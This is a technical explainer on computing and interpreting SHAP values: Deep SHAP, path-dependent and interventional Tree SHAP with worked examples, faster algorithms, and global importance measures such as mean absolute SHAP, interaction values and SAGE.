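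Across 14 explanation tasks, ShapleyOG had the lowest overall error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations. It sometimes needed about half as many evaluations as OddSHAP to reach the same accuracy. Other methods did better on some tasks with 20 or fewer features.

Choosing the coalitions for ShapleyOG also takes time, up to about 15 minutes for 8,192 evaluations on the larger tasks. OddSHAP reaches a given accuracy sooner if one evaluation takes a hundredth of a second, but ShapleyOG is more accurate for the same total computing time once an evaluation takes about a tenth of a second or more. ShapleyOG therefore suits slow models, or value functions that average over many background rows.

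### Deep SHAP

Lundberg and Lee also proposed Deep SHAP, a faster method for neural networks that uses the network's structure. It breaks the network into simple components, such as linear layers and activation functions, whose SHAP values are easy to calculate. For each component, it divides an input's SHAP value by the difference between the input and its average. This gives a multiplier, the change in output per unit of input. Deep SHAP then works backwards through the network, combining the multipliers much as the chain rule combines derivatives. This takes far less computation than Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee ran with 50,000 samples to explain images of handwritten digits.

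The chain rule for multipliers is exact only if the components combine linearly. For example, suppose a network adds two inputs, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with 0. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (2, 1), the output rises from 0 to 2. The sum of the inputs rises by 3, so the multiplier is 2/3 and Deep SHAP gives the features 1.33 and 0.67. The exact Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5, because the first feature alone raises the output to 1 while the second alone leaves it at 0. Both pairs of values add up to 2, so local accuracy holds. But the error comes from the chain rule, not from sampling, so running the method for longer would not remove it.

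## Computing SHAP values for decision trees

Deep SHAP uses a neural network's structure to save time, but its results are approximate. For decision trees, SHAP values can be computed quickly and without sampling error. Lundberg and colleagues published the first algorithm to do this, Tree SHAP, in 2018, and in 2019 they released it with a second version in the TreeExplainer package.

Additivity helps make the calculation possible because it lets us explain each tree in an ensemble separately and add the results. For a boosted classifier, the trees' outputs add up to log-odds, so the attributions are in log-odds too.

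Only a few features matter at each leaf, which an input reaches by passing every test on the path from the root. We can treat each leaf as a small game, in which a coalition is worth the leaf's output times the fraction of cases that would arrive there. A feature that no test on the path uses is a null player in this game. Its contribution is zero, and removing it from an ordering of the features doesn't change the others' contributions. A leaf ten levels down therefore has at most ten players that matter, even if the model has a thousand features.

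A small model with two correlated features can show how the algorithms work and where they differ. It outputs 1 if features A and B are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The table gives the share of the training data with each of the four combinations of A and B.

| | B = 0 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| A = 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For the input (1, 1), the base value is 0.25 and the prediction is 1, which leaves 0.75 to divide between A and B.

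### Path-dependent Tree SHAP

Tree software usually records how many training samples reached each node. The 2018 algorithm, now known as path-dependent Tree SHAP, uses these counts to deal with absent features. To find the value of a coalition $S$, it starts at the root and applies three rules:

1. At a leaf, return the leaf's output.
2. At a split on a feature in $S$, follow the branch that $x$ takes.
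3. At a split on an absent feature, follow both branches and average the results, weighting each branch by its share of the node's training samples.

Suppose the tree splits on A first and then, where A is 1, on B. Half of the samples have A = 1, and half of those have B = 1. With neither feature known, the recursion returns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With A known, it goes straight to the split on B and returns 0.5. With B known, it averages over A's branches and again returns 0.5. Each feature therefore adds 0.25 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so each has a SHAP value of 0.375, the average of the two.

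Running this recursion for every coalition is slow. For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves each, Lundberg and colleagues give the running time for explaining one prediction as $O(TLM2^M)$, which means it grows in proportion to this expression.

The fast algorithm gets the same numbers by sending all the coalitions down the tree together. For a particular leaf, let $z_j$ be the share of training samples that goes the leaf's way at the split on feature $j$. Let $o_j$ be 1 if $x$ goes that way too, and 0 if it does not. At a leaf with output $u$, a coalition's value is $u$ times one factor for each feature on the path, which is $o_j$ if the feature is known and $z_j$ if it is absent. With $P$ as the set of features on the path and $d$ as their number, the leaf contributes the following amount to feature $i$:

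$$\phi_i = u\,(o_i - z_i) \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{i\}} \frac{s!\,(d-1-s)!}{d!} \prod_{j \in S} o_j \prod_{\substack{j \in P \setminus S \\ j \neq i}} z_j .$$

This sum still has $2^{d-1}$ terms. But the Shapley weight depends only on the size of $S$, so the algorithm needs just one total for each size. It keeps these totals in a list $w_0, \dots, w_d$ as it moves down the path, where $w_k$ is the weighted total for coalitions that contain $k$ of the path's features. It updates the list with two operations.

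EXTEND adds a feature when the path reaches a new split. A coalition that leaves the feature out keeps its size and gains a factor of $z$, while one that includes it grows by one and gains a factor of $o$. If $d$ counts the new feature, the update is

$$w_k \leftarrow \frac{z\,(d-k)\,w_k + o\,k\,w_{k-1}}{d+1}.$$

UNWIND reverses EXTEND for any one feature, regardless of when the algorithm added it. At a leaf, the algorithm unwinds each feature in turn, adds up the remaining list and multiplies the total by $u(o_i - z_i)$. When a path splits on the same feature twice, the algorithm also uses UNWIND to remove the feature, then multiplies the two shares and puts the feature back once, so that it still counts as one player.

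In the example, only the leaf for A = B = 1 has a nonzero output, and both features have $z = 0.5$ and $o = 1$ there. The list develops as follows:

| Step | $w_0$ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | | |
| EXTEND with A | 0.25 | 0.5 | |
| EXTEND with B | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| UNWIND B | 0.25 | 0.5 | |

The last row adds up to 0.75, and multiplying by 1 − 0.5 gives B its 0.375. Unwinding A instead gives the same result.

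The version of EXTEND printed in the 2018 and 2019 preprints mistakenly uses the old length of the list where the new length belongs. In the 2019 preprint, this would set the empty coalition's weight to zero at the first split, while the 2018 preprint skips the update at that split. The released software is a safer guide for implementation, because Lundberg and colleagues checked it against the slow recursion on thousands of random models.

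In a tree of depth $D$, each EXTEND or UNWIND takes at most about $D$ steps. Each leaf requires up to $D$ unwindings, so the total cost is $O(TLD^2)$. For a model with 100 features and trees of depth 10, this reduces the factor multiplying $TL$ from about $10^{32}$ to 100. Lundberg and colleagues reported that explaining one prediction from an XGBoost model of this size with 1,000 trees took 0.08 seconds.

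### Interventional Tree SHAP

The second algorithm uses the interventional value function, so it fills in absent features from background data. It handles one background row $r$ at a time. Each coalition then corresponds to a hybrid input, with the known features from $x$ and the absent ones from $r$. A single pass down the tree shows where all the hybrids end up:

- Where $x$ and $r$ take the same branch, every hybrid takes it.
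- Where they part, the hybrids with the split feature known follow $x$ and the others follow $r$, so the algorithm explores both branches.
- Where the path has already parted on the same feature, the earlier choice determines the branch.

At a leaf, let $V$ be the number of features on which $x$ and $r$ have parted, and $U$ the number of these for which the path followed $x$. The only coalitions that reach the leaf are those that contain all $U$ of these features and none of the other $V - U$. A feature that followed $x$ earns credit when it is the last of the $U$ to arrive and none of the others has come yet. A feature that followed $r$ loses credit when its arrival takes the hybrid away from the leaf. Counting the orders in which this happens gives

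$$\frac{(U-1)!\,(V-U)!}{V!}\,u \quad\text{and}\quad -\frac{U!\,(V-U-1)!}{V!}\,u$$

for the two kinds of feature.

In the example, a background row with A = B = 0 differs from $x$ on both features. The leaf for A = B = 1 then has $U = V = 2$, and each feature gets 1/2. The table gives the results for all four kinds of background row.

| Background row | Share of rows | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
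| neither | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B only | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| A only | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| weighted average | | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The algorithm passes the positive and negative amounts back up the tree so that it doesn't repeat work for every feature at every leaf. At each node where $x$ and $r$ take different branches, it assigns these amounts to the feature used for the split. The work per node is constant, so the total running time with $R$ background rows is $O(TRL)$. For trees of depth 10, the two algorithms therefore scale similarly when $R$ is around 100. Lundberg and colleagues used 200 rows.

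The pseudocode for this algorithm also mistakenly skips the leaf that the background row $r$ reaches, where $U = 0$. If the tree's output were 5 for $r$ and 6 for $x$, and a single feature sent them down different branches, that feature would get a SHAP value of 6 instead of 1.

Lundberg and colleagues designed this version to explain non-linear functions of the trees' output, such as the model's error on a particular case. To do this, they combined it with Deep SHAP's chain rule, which makes the results approximate. For the trees' own output, the attributions are exact for the chosen background rows. But those rows are usually a sample, and the mean squared error from sampling is inversely proportional to the number of rows. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the SHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 rows.

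### One function, two trees

A tree for A AND B could also split on B first and then, where B is 1, on A. It would give the same output for every input, but the path-dependent recursion would use different weights, because 35% of the samples have B = 1 and about 71% of those have A = 1. The recursion returns 0.35 when only A is known and 0.714 when only B is known.

| Method | $v(A)$ | $v(B)$ | A gets | B gets |
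|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, A first | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Path-dependent, B first | 0.35 | 0.714 | 0.193 | 0.557 |
| Conditional | 0.50 | 0.714 | 0.268 | 0.482 |
| Interventional | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.300 | 0.450 |

Every row adds up to 0.75, so checking local accuracy would not reveal a problem. But the path-dependent method divides the credit equally for one tree and gives B almost three times as much as A for the other.

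The columns for $v(A)$ and $v(B)$ show why. In the tree that splits on A first, if A is known, the recursion weights B's branches using only the samples with A = 1, which gives the conditional value. If only B is known, the recursion weights A's branches by their shares of all samples, even though A = 1 is more common among samples with B = 1, so the result is the interventional value. In these two trees, the method treats the feature split on first conditionally and the other interventionally. An ensemble with equal numbers of both trees would give A 0.284 and B 0.466, halfway between the conditional and interventional attributions.

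If features A and B were independent, all four rows would be the same. Fever and cough were independent in Models A and B, so the order of the splits could not affect the path-dependent values. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) calls this dependence on split order the "path dependency problem" and attributes it to an implicit assumption that the features in the splits are independent of the others.

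In this example, standard software would split on B first, because that reduces the mean squared error by 0.116, while splitting on A first reduces it by only 0.063. Training does not always favor one tree so clearly. Filom and colleagues give an example in which the choice is almost a tie. Their model has two features, the horizontal position $X_1$ and the vertical position $X_2$ in a square. It outputs 2.03 in the lower half, 1 in the upper left quarter and 2 in the upper right quarter. One tree splits on $X_2$ first, and the other on $X_1$. The variance that remains after the first split is 0.160 for one tree and 0.158 for the other, so a slightly different training sample could reverse the choice.

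The upper left quarter contains 27% of the data. For inputs there, their parameters lead to these attributions:

| Method | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, $X_2$ first | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, $X_1$ first | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Interventional, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |

The feature that lowers the output most depends on which tree the software happened to build. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. For that purpose, Filom and colleagues, who worked at a financial company, prefer attributions that depend only on the model's inputs and outputs, as interventional values do.

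### What "exact" and "consistent" mean for trees

Lundberg and colleagues describe TreeExplainer's values as exact and guaranteed to be consistent. For the path-dependent version, both claims are true of the game defined by the tree's recursion, $v(S)$. The algorithm averages over all feature orders without sampling, so it computes that game's Shapley values exactly. Because the recursion only approximates the conditional expectation, the results are not the exact Shapley values of the conditional expectation itself.

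Consistency has the same limit. If all of a feature's marginal contributions in the recursion rise, its attribution cannot fall. But rearranging the tree can lower those contributions even when the feature becomes more important in the function. Suppose we take the tree for A AND B that splits on B first, add 0.1 to the output whenever B = 1, and build the new model as a tree that splits on A first. Both of B's marginal contributions rise, whether we calculate them conditionally or interventionally, and its interventional attribution rises from 0.450 to 0.515. But its path-dependent attribution falls from 0.557 to 0.433.

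Lundberg and colleagues criticised Saabas values for this kind of reversal. Tree SHAP is less prone to it, because the reversal occurs there only when features are correlated. This example is artificial, since training would put B first in both models. But when two splits are almost equally good, their order can change between training runs for no important reason.

Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, measured how far path-dependent values are from conditional ones. In their analysis, the recursion assumes that the probability of taking a branch depends only on the earlier splits on the path. A known feature further down the tree therefore cannot affect that probability, just as B could not affect the weights of A's branches. To be able to calculate the true conditional values, they simulated 10,000 cases with five normally distributed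 features and a correlation of 0.7 between each pair, then trained a random forest on them. The path-dependent values had an average relative error of about 66% per feature. The method performed well when the features were independent.

They also proposed a more accurate estimator. For each leaf, it counts the training samples in the leaf and divides by the number that satisfy the leaf's conditions on the known features, wherever in the tree those conditions appear. It then rescales the results so that the leaves' probabilities add up to 1. The estimator reduced the average error to about 18% per feature. But the amount of computation can grow exponentially with the depth of the tree, and explaining 1,000 predictions on census data took 64 seconds instead of 3.

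There are theoretical reasons to doubt that anyone can repair the recursion without much more computation. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved that computing conditional SHAP values is #P-hard when the training data serve as the distribution, even for a model that simply returns one of its features. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems that researchers believe have no efficient solution. The difficulty comes from correlations among the features, so using a simpler model doesn't help.

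If all the features are independent, Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing SHAP values is essentially as hard as computing the model's average output. Their method calculates this average under several altered versions of the distribution, then solves a set of linear equations to find the total value of the coalitions of each size. A tree's average output is easy to compute as the sum of its leaves' outputs, each weighted by the product of the branch probabilities along its path. The average is #P-hard to compute for logistic regression with probabilities as outputs, so exact SHAP values are harder to compute for that model than for a tree ensemble with a million leaves.

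### The 2019 benchmark

When TreeExplainer appeared, the main alternatives were Saabas values and slower model-agnostic methods, which work for any model. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that accurate model-agnostic results for their kidney disease data, which covered 10,745 visits and 333 features, would have taken almost two days of processor time. They estimated that interaction values, which assign credit to pairs of features, would have taken more than three years.

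They also compared eight explanation methods using 21 metrics. Three covered running time, local accuracy and whether theory guarantees consistency. The other 18 tested whether a method had found the features that matter. Each of these tests kept or removed the features the method ranked highest, then measured the model's output or accuracy. Features were ranked in three ways, by the most positive attributions, the most negative, or the largest in absolute value. Hidden features were also replaced in three ways, with averages, values from random training samples, or values predicted from the other features. Each test used 100 inputs for each of ten models trained on different splits of the data.

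The comparison covered three types of model on each of three datasets, one of kidney data and two synthetic. TreeExplainer had the best overall results on all three datasets.

Some of this advantage was built into the scoring. Lundberg and colleagues awarded the consistency points on theoretical grounds, without testing for reversals between trees. The other 18 metrics cannot show which value function is right, because each way of hiding features favours a different one. Lundberg and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the hidden values favours methods that credit correlated features. The benchmark is good evidence that Tree SHAP improved on Saabas values and on the sampling methods of 2019, though newer estimators have since overtaken those sampling methods.

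### Faster algorithms

Later algorithms avoid the list of coalition sizes. Suppose each of the other features is known with probability $p$, independently of the rest. If we calculate feature $i$'s expected marginal contribution and average it over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1, the result is its Shapley value. For a single leaf of a path-dependent tree, this gives

$$\phi_i = u\,(o_i - z_i) \int_0^1 \prod_{\substack{j \in P \\ j \neq i}} \bigl[(1-p)\,z_j + p\,o_j\bigr]\,dp .$$

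For the tree that splits on A first, the product for feature A is $0.5 + 0.5p$. Its average is 0.75, which leads to 0.375 as before. Because this product is linear in $p$, its value at $p = 1/2$ equals its average. Longer paths give polynomials of higher degree, and a standard technique called Gauss–Legendre quadrature finds their averages exactly from a few well-chosen values of $p$. For a path with $d$ features, $d/2$ values (rounded up) are enough.

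*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) found that eight values of $p$ reach the limit of ordinary computer precision even for very deep trees. It credits *TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) with first applying the technique to trees. Because the number of values is fixed, the work per node no longer grows with depth. On 12 XGBoost models, the new algorithm was between 1.06 and 10.6 times as fast as the original on an ordinary processor, with a median of 3.8. For 1,000 trees up to 16 levels deep, the time to explain 1,000 predictions fell from 7.8 seconds to 1.3.

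It is also more accurate for deep trees. The original algorithm can lose precision when large terms nearly cancel, and in one test its attributions stopped adding up to the prediction once trees were deeper than 32 levels. Unlike Kernel SHAP, Tree SHAP does not force the attributions to add up to the prediction, so a wrong total is a warning of rounding errors.

Linear TreeSHAP, a 2022 algorithm, has a running time that grows with $D$ instead of $D^2$. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports that it was about 4 to 20 times as fast as the original TreeSHAP on five text-classification tasks with trees up to 100 levels deep. But Wettenstein and colleagues describe Linear TreeSHAP as numerically unstable, and Li and colleagues found that an earlier version in its authors' code was even less stable.

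Other researchers have reduced the computation that background data requires. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) presents one algorithm for several versions of SHAP. It also describes PLTreeShap, which processes the trees and background rows in advance. The computation PLTreeShap needs grows with the number of background rows plus the number of predictions, instead of their product. With 1,000 of each, the sum is 2,000 and the product is a million.

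Filom and colleagues need no separate background sample for CatBoost, a package whose trees apply the same test at every node of a level. In these trees, all inputs that reach the same leaf have the same interventional attributions. Their method can therefore calculate the attributions for every leaf in advance and look them up to explain a prediction. The calculation uses the share of training data in each leaf, which the model already stores.

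### Which version the software computes

TreeExplainer used the path-dependent version by default in 2019, but the default was interventional by the time Filom and colleagues wrote. The interventional version needs background data, but many users supply only a model. Wettenstein and colleagues give an example of this with an XGBoost model, where the SHAP library returns path-dependent values from XGBoost's own code. They describe the path-dependent version as the most widely used in practice. XGBoost's developers have merged the group's faster algorithm for the release after version 3.2.0.

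"Tree SHAP values" reported in a paper without further detail may therefore be either version. Analysts can choose the version with the library's `feature_perturbation` setting. Readers need to know that choice and the background data to interpret the values.

The table compares both versions with Kernel SHAP in its usual interventional form, where $K$ is the number of coalitions it evaluates.

| | Path-dependent Tree SHAP | Interventional Tree SHAP | Kernel SHAP |
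|---|---|---|---|
| Models | trees | trees | any |
| Value function | weights branches by training shares | averages over $R$ background rows | averages over $R$ background rows |
| Exactness | exact for the tree's own $v$ | exact for the chosen rows | an estimate unless it evaluates every coalition |
| Cost per prediction | $O(TLD^2)$ | $O(TRL)$ | up to $KR$ runs of the model, plus a regression |
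| Local accuracy | yes | yes | yes |
| Symmetry, null effects and consistency | for the tree's own $v$ | yes | only guaranteed with every coalition |
| Same result for two trees with the same function | not if features are correlated | yes | yes, with the same coalitions and rows |

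## From single predictions to the whole model

A SHAP value explains one prediction, but many SHAP users want to know what a model relies on in general. *Explainable AI needs formalization* illustrates the difference with age as a predictor. A global method gives age one importance score, while a local method gives it a separate score for each patient.

Global scores can be a poor guide to single cases. In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues trained boosted trees to rate the sentiment of airline tweets, with 1,686 words as features. For each of 2,928 test tweets, they took the word that each explanation method ranked as most negative and replaced its value with the value from a random training tweet. If the word had lowered the score, this should raise it. SHAP values produced the largest total rise because they can rank a different word first for each tweet, while a global score has the same top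 word for all of them. For gain and permutation importance, the top word was "thank", which lowers the score when it is missing, and for split count it was "to".

### Mean absolute SHAP

The usual way to get a global score from SHAP is to explain many predictions and average the sizes of each feature's attributions. For $n$ inputs $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(n)}$, the mean absolute SHAP of feature $i$ is

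$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \bigl|\phi_i(x^{(k)})\bigr|.$$

Models A and B show why the absolute value is used. The table gives the SHAP values for all four kinds of patient, which are equally common. A patient without a cough still has a known value for cough, which is "no".

| Patient | Fever in A | Cough in A | Fever in B | Cough in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both symptoms | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |
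| fever only | 10 | −30 | 10 | −35 |
| cough only | −30 | 10 | −30 | 15 |
| neither | −10 | −10 | −10 | −15 |
| average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| average size | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |

Each feature's SHAP values average to zero across the patients, because SHAP compares each patient's prediction with the average prediction. Averaging the absolute values instead ranks cough above fever in Model B, which corrects the order given by gain and split count.

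In a linear model with independent features, a feature's mean absolute SHAP value is the absolute value of its coefficient times the feature's average distance from its mean. The score therefore depends on the dataset as well as the model. If two hospitals use the same model and each compares patients with its own average, age will score lower at a hospital that treats only people in their seventies than at a general hospital, because its patients' ages vary less.

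Scientists use aggregate SHAP values widely. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) lists ten recent examples. One study of ageing used them to identify the top 20 of 48 medical measurements. A study of wastewater treatment picked the top 4 of 32 features to examine more closely. A third, which predicted alcohol misuse from brain images, selected the features that scored at least twice the average.

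### Which guarantees survive the averaging

These averages keep SHAP's guarantee about null effects, since a feature that adds nothing to any coalition for any input scores zero, but they don't keep local accuracy or consistency. Lundberg and colleagues nevertheless wrote in 2019 that averaged SHAP values keep the theoretical guarantees. *Predicting onward care needs at admission to reduce discharge delay*, a clinical study, also counts it as a strength of SHAP that explanations are "globally consistent" and so can be combined across predictions.

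Local accuracy fails for these scores because positive and negative attributions can't cancel once we take their absolute values. In Model A, the two scores add up to 40, but the predictions differ from the base value by an average of 30 (60 for one patient and 20 for each of the other three). The scores also don't measure how well the model performs. If we replaced every patient's true score with a random number, Model A would predict nothing useful, but both symptoms would still score 20.

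Consistency does not carry over to the mean absolute score because it concerns signed values. Suppose a feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability and has a coefficient of 8 in a linear model, so that its SHAP value is −4 or 4. If the coefficient is cut to 2, the SHAP values become −1 and 1. For a person with the value 0, the feature's marginal contributions all rise from −4 to −1, so its attribution rises too, as consistency requires. But the attribution's absolute value falls, and the mean absolute score drops from 4 to 1.

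The lower score is reasonable because the model now relies less on the feature, but it does not follow from the consistency property. If the features are independent and the dataset also serves as the background, each marginal contribution averages zero over the dataset. A change to the model therefore cannot raise a feature's contributions for some people without lowering them for others, so consistency never applies to the whole population at once. Mean absolute SHAP ranks the features correctly in Model B, which counts in its favour, but the theorem does not guarantee that ranking.

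### Rare effects and summary plots

An average also combines how common an effect is with how large it is. Suppose that 1% of people have an abnormal blood test that raises their risk score by 2 points. Their SHAP value for the test is 1.98 and everyone else's is −0.02, so the mean absolute SHAP value is about 0.04. A feature that moves everybody's score up or down by 0.1 would rank well above the blood test.

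Lundberg and colleagues designed the SHAP summary plot to keep this information. Each feature has a row, and the rows are ordered by mean absolute SHAP value. Each person appears as one dot in every row, positioned by the SHAP value and coloured by the feature's value. Dots pile up where many people have similar SHAP values.

In 2019 they drew such a plot for a model of mortality, trained on health-survey records of 14,407 people with 79 features. Many of the medical measurements had long tails to the right. Blood protein, for example, had little importance on average but a large effect on the predicted risk of a few people. A bar chart of averages would have hidden these rare effects, which nearly always raised the risk. In the model, an abnormal measurement could predict a much earlier death, but no measurement predicted an unusually long life. *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding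 with Explainable AI for Trees* (2020), the journal version of the study, lists these rare but strong risk factors first among its medical results.

### Dependence plots and interaction values

A SHAP dependence plot shows one feature in more detail, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. The older partial dependence plot has a single line showing the model's average output as the feature is set to one value after another. The SHAP plot has a dot for each person, so it also shows how much the feature's effect varies among people with the same value.

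A smaller mortality model from 2018 covered 9,932 people and 14 features. High systolic blood pressure raised the predicted risk by amounts that varied widely between people. Colouring the dots by age showed that age accounted for most of the difference, with high blood pressure raising the prediction more for younger people.

To measure such effects directly, Lundberg and colleagues introduced SHAP interaction values, based on an index from game theory. For two features $i$ and $j$, the interaction value is

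$$\Phi_{ij} = \frac{1}{2(M-1)} \sum_{S \,\not\ni\, i,j} \binom{M-2}{s}^{-1} \bigl[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\bigr].$$

The sum runs over the coalitions $S$ that contain neither feature, and the bracket measures how much more the two add together than separately once the features in $S$ are known. The 2 in the denominator splits the result equally, so that $\Phi_{ij} = \Phi_{ji}$. What remains of a feature's SHAP value is its main effect:

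$$\Phi_{ii} = \phi_i - \sum_{j \neq i} \Phi_{ij}.$$

With two features, $S$ must be empty, so the weight is 1/2. For the patient with both symptoms in Model A, the interaction value is (80 − 40 − 40 + 20)/2 = 10. Each symptom's 30 points therefore consist of a main effect of 20 and a 10-point share of the interaction. The same calculation for the other patients gives the following values for fever.

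| Patient | SHAP value of fever | Main effect | Share of interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| both symptoms | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| fever only | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| cough only | −30 | −20 | −10 |
| neither | −10 | −20 | 10 |

A dependence plot for fever would show patients with fever at two heights, 30 and 10. If we plot only the main effect, both dots move to 20, because the whole spread came from the interaction with cough. In the 2018 mortality model, the main effects of blood pressure likewise had very little vertical spread, and its interaction with age accounted for most of the rest. In the 2019 kidney disease model, the same kind of plot showed that high blood urea nitrogen was a worse sign in patients with many white blood cells.

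Interaction values cover only pairs of features, so the main effects can be misleading when three or more features work together. In the earlier model that outputs 6 only if three features are all present, each feature has a SHAP value of 2. Its interaction value with each of the other two is 1.5, which leaves a main effect of −1, even though the feature alone does not change the output.

### Grouping people by explanation

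SHAP values can also help group cases. Ordinary clustering compares features measured in different units, such as years and dollars, so somebody must decide how many dollars count as much as a year. SHAP values are all in the units of the model's output, so clustering them avoids this choice. It also ignores differences between cases that do not affect the prediction.

Lundberg and colleagues call this supervised clustering. They applied it to the income predictions for 2,000 people in the census data and got groups whose members had similar predictions for similar reasons.

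To test the groups, they predicted the model's output for each person from the average of that person's group and calculated $R^2$ as they merged the groups one by one. Clusters based on SHAP values kept a higher $R^2$ than clusters based on Saabas values, and the advantage was larger in a model of Alzheimer's disease with 200 gene-expression features. This test rather favours both methods, because each satisfies local accuracy, so people with nearly the same attributions must have nearly the same predictions. It shows that SHAP clusters summarise the model's output well, but not that they correspond to real subgroups of patients or earners.

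### SHAP values of the loss

The attributions so far explain a model's prediction, whether or not it is right. When the true outcome is known, attributions can explain the model's error instead. The value function is then the loss, such as the squared error, and a negative attribution means the feature made the prediction more accurate.

In Model A, the patient with a fever but no cough has a true score of 0. If neither symptom is known, the expected output is 20 and the squared error is 400. Learning about the fever raises the expected output to 40 and the error to 1,600. Learning next that there is no cough brings both to 0. In the other order, learning that there is no cough brings the error to 0, and learning about the fever doesn't change it. Averaging over the two orders gives fever (1,200 + 0)/2 = 600 and cough (−1,600 − 400)/2 = −1,000. The fever moved the prediction away from the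 true score, and the absence of a cough more than corrected this.

Lundberg and colleagues used this idea to monitor a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take. They trained it on the first year of records and simulated its use in the hospital over the next three years. Partway through, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 to imitate a software bug. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the SHAP values of the loss for the room 6 feature changed clearly when the swap began.

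It didn't show up in the overall error because the two rooms handled only some of the procedures, and the extra error was small compared with the normal variation in the total. Separating the loss by feature removed most of that variation.

The plots also revealed two problems that the researchers had not planted. The loss attributed to general anaesthesia rose sharply for a time because the hospital's electronic records were misconfigured. The feature for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, improved the model's predictions at first but slowly began to make them worse, because changes in technology and staffing had altered how long the relevant procedure took. These two findings are stronger evidence for the method than the swapped rooms, where the researchers knew which plot to look at. However, a hospital that watches one plot per feature will see some jumps due to chance, and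 it can draw the plots only once it knows how long the procedures actually took.

### SAGE: a game for the whole dataset

Mean absolute SHAP solves a separate game for each input and then combines the answers. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define a single game for the whole dataset. Their method, SAGE, takes the value of a coalition to be the amount by which its features reduce the model's expected loss:

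$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\bigr].$$

Here $Y$ is the true outcome, $\ell$ is the loss, $f_S(X_S)$ is the model's expected output given the features in $S$, and $f_\varnothing$ is its average output. The SAGE values are the Shapley values of this game.

In Models A and B, where the predictions are perfect, the game uses only numbers from the discussion of gain. In Model A, either symptom alone reduces the mean squared error by 400, and both together reduce it by 1,200. Each symptom adds 400 if it comes first and 800 if it comes second, so each is credited with the average, 600.

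| Score | Fever in A | Cough in A | Total | Fever in B | Cough in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| SAGE | 600 | 600 | 1,200 | 600 | 825 | 1,425 |

A model's SAGE scores add up to the reduction in error it achieves. Consistency also applies directly to each feature's contributions to predictive power. SAGE takes no absolute values, so a score can be negative, which means that the feature makes the model less accurate on average.

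SAGE values are also the averages of the SHAP values of the loss, with the sign reversed. For fever in Model A, the reductions in squared error for the four kinds of patient are 1,800, −600, 1,000 and 200, which average 600. SAGE averages over the absent features before calculating the loss. If we calculated the loss for each filled-in input and averaged afterwards, every SAGE value in Model A would double.

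Calculating the average by explaining each case separately is slow. Covert and colleagues instead sampled cases and feature orders together, and found that explaining cases one by one took 100 to 10,000 times as many model evaluations.

The SAGE study tested the method by choosing several thousand subsets of features for each of five datasets, retraining a model on each subset, and comparing the model's performance with the sum of the subset's SAGE scores. The correlation was 0.99 for bank marketing data but only 0.49 for images of handwritten digits. Permutation importance, which is much simpler, had a correlation within about 0.003 of SAGE's on every dataset. The study describes mean absolute SHAP as unrelated to performance but did not include it in these tests, so the case for using SAGE instead rests on how the measures are defined, not on a direct comparison.

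In another test, they corrupted one feature of the bank data at a time, for instance by recording the length of calls in seconds or hours instead of minutes. The SAGE value of the corrupted feature fell sharply. Unlike the swapped operating rooms, these errors also reduced overall accuracy, so the problem was already visible and SAGE helped to locate it.

SAGE, like SHAP, depends on the choice of value function. Its definition uses conditional expectations, but Covert and colleagues' algorithm fills in absent features regardless of the known ones. For the model $f = x_1$, where $x_2$ copies the coin flip $x_1$ and the outcome equals $x_1$, the conditional version splits the 0.25 reduction in squared error equally between the two features, while the interventional version gives it all to $x_1$. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) objects to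 the conditional version because giving credit to a feature like $x_2$ can mislead scientists who want to know which variables matter.

*Feature Importance* (2023) questions what a Shapley value of 7.2 means, and why anyone should expect importance to be additive when features interact. SAGE values at least have clear units. But fever's 600 in Model A is the average of the 400 that fever achieves alone and the 800 that the model would lose without it. An analyst who needs either of those two numbers should calculate it directly.

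### Can a feature with a low score be dropped?

People often rank features to decide which ones to remove. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, argue that the Shapley axioms can work against this goal. In the example of the three men in the quiz, the second man gets 2 of the 5 dollars because he would have been useful if the first man had been absent. But the first man is there, and the group would earn the same 5 dollars without the second. Sarpong and Commey likewise treat using global Shapley scores for feature selection as a separate modelling decision that needs a game suited to the purpose.

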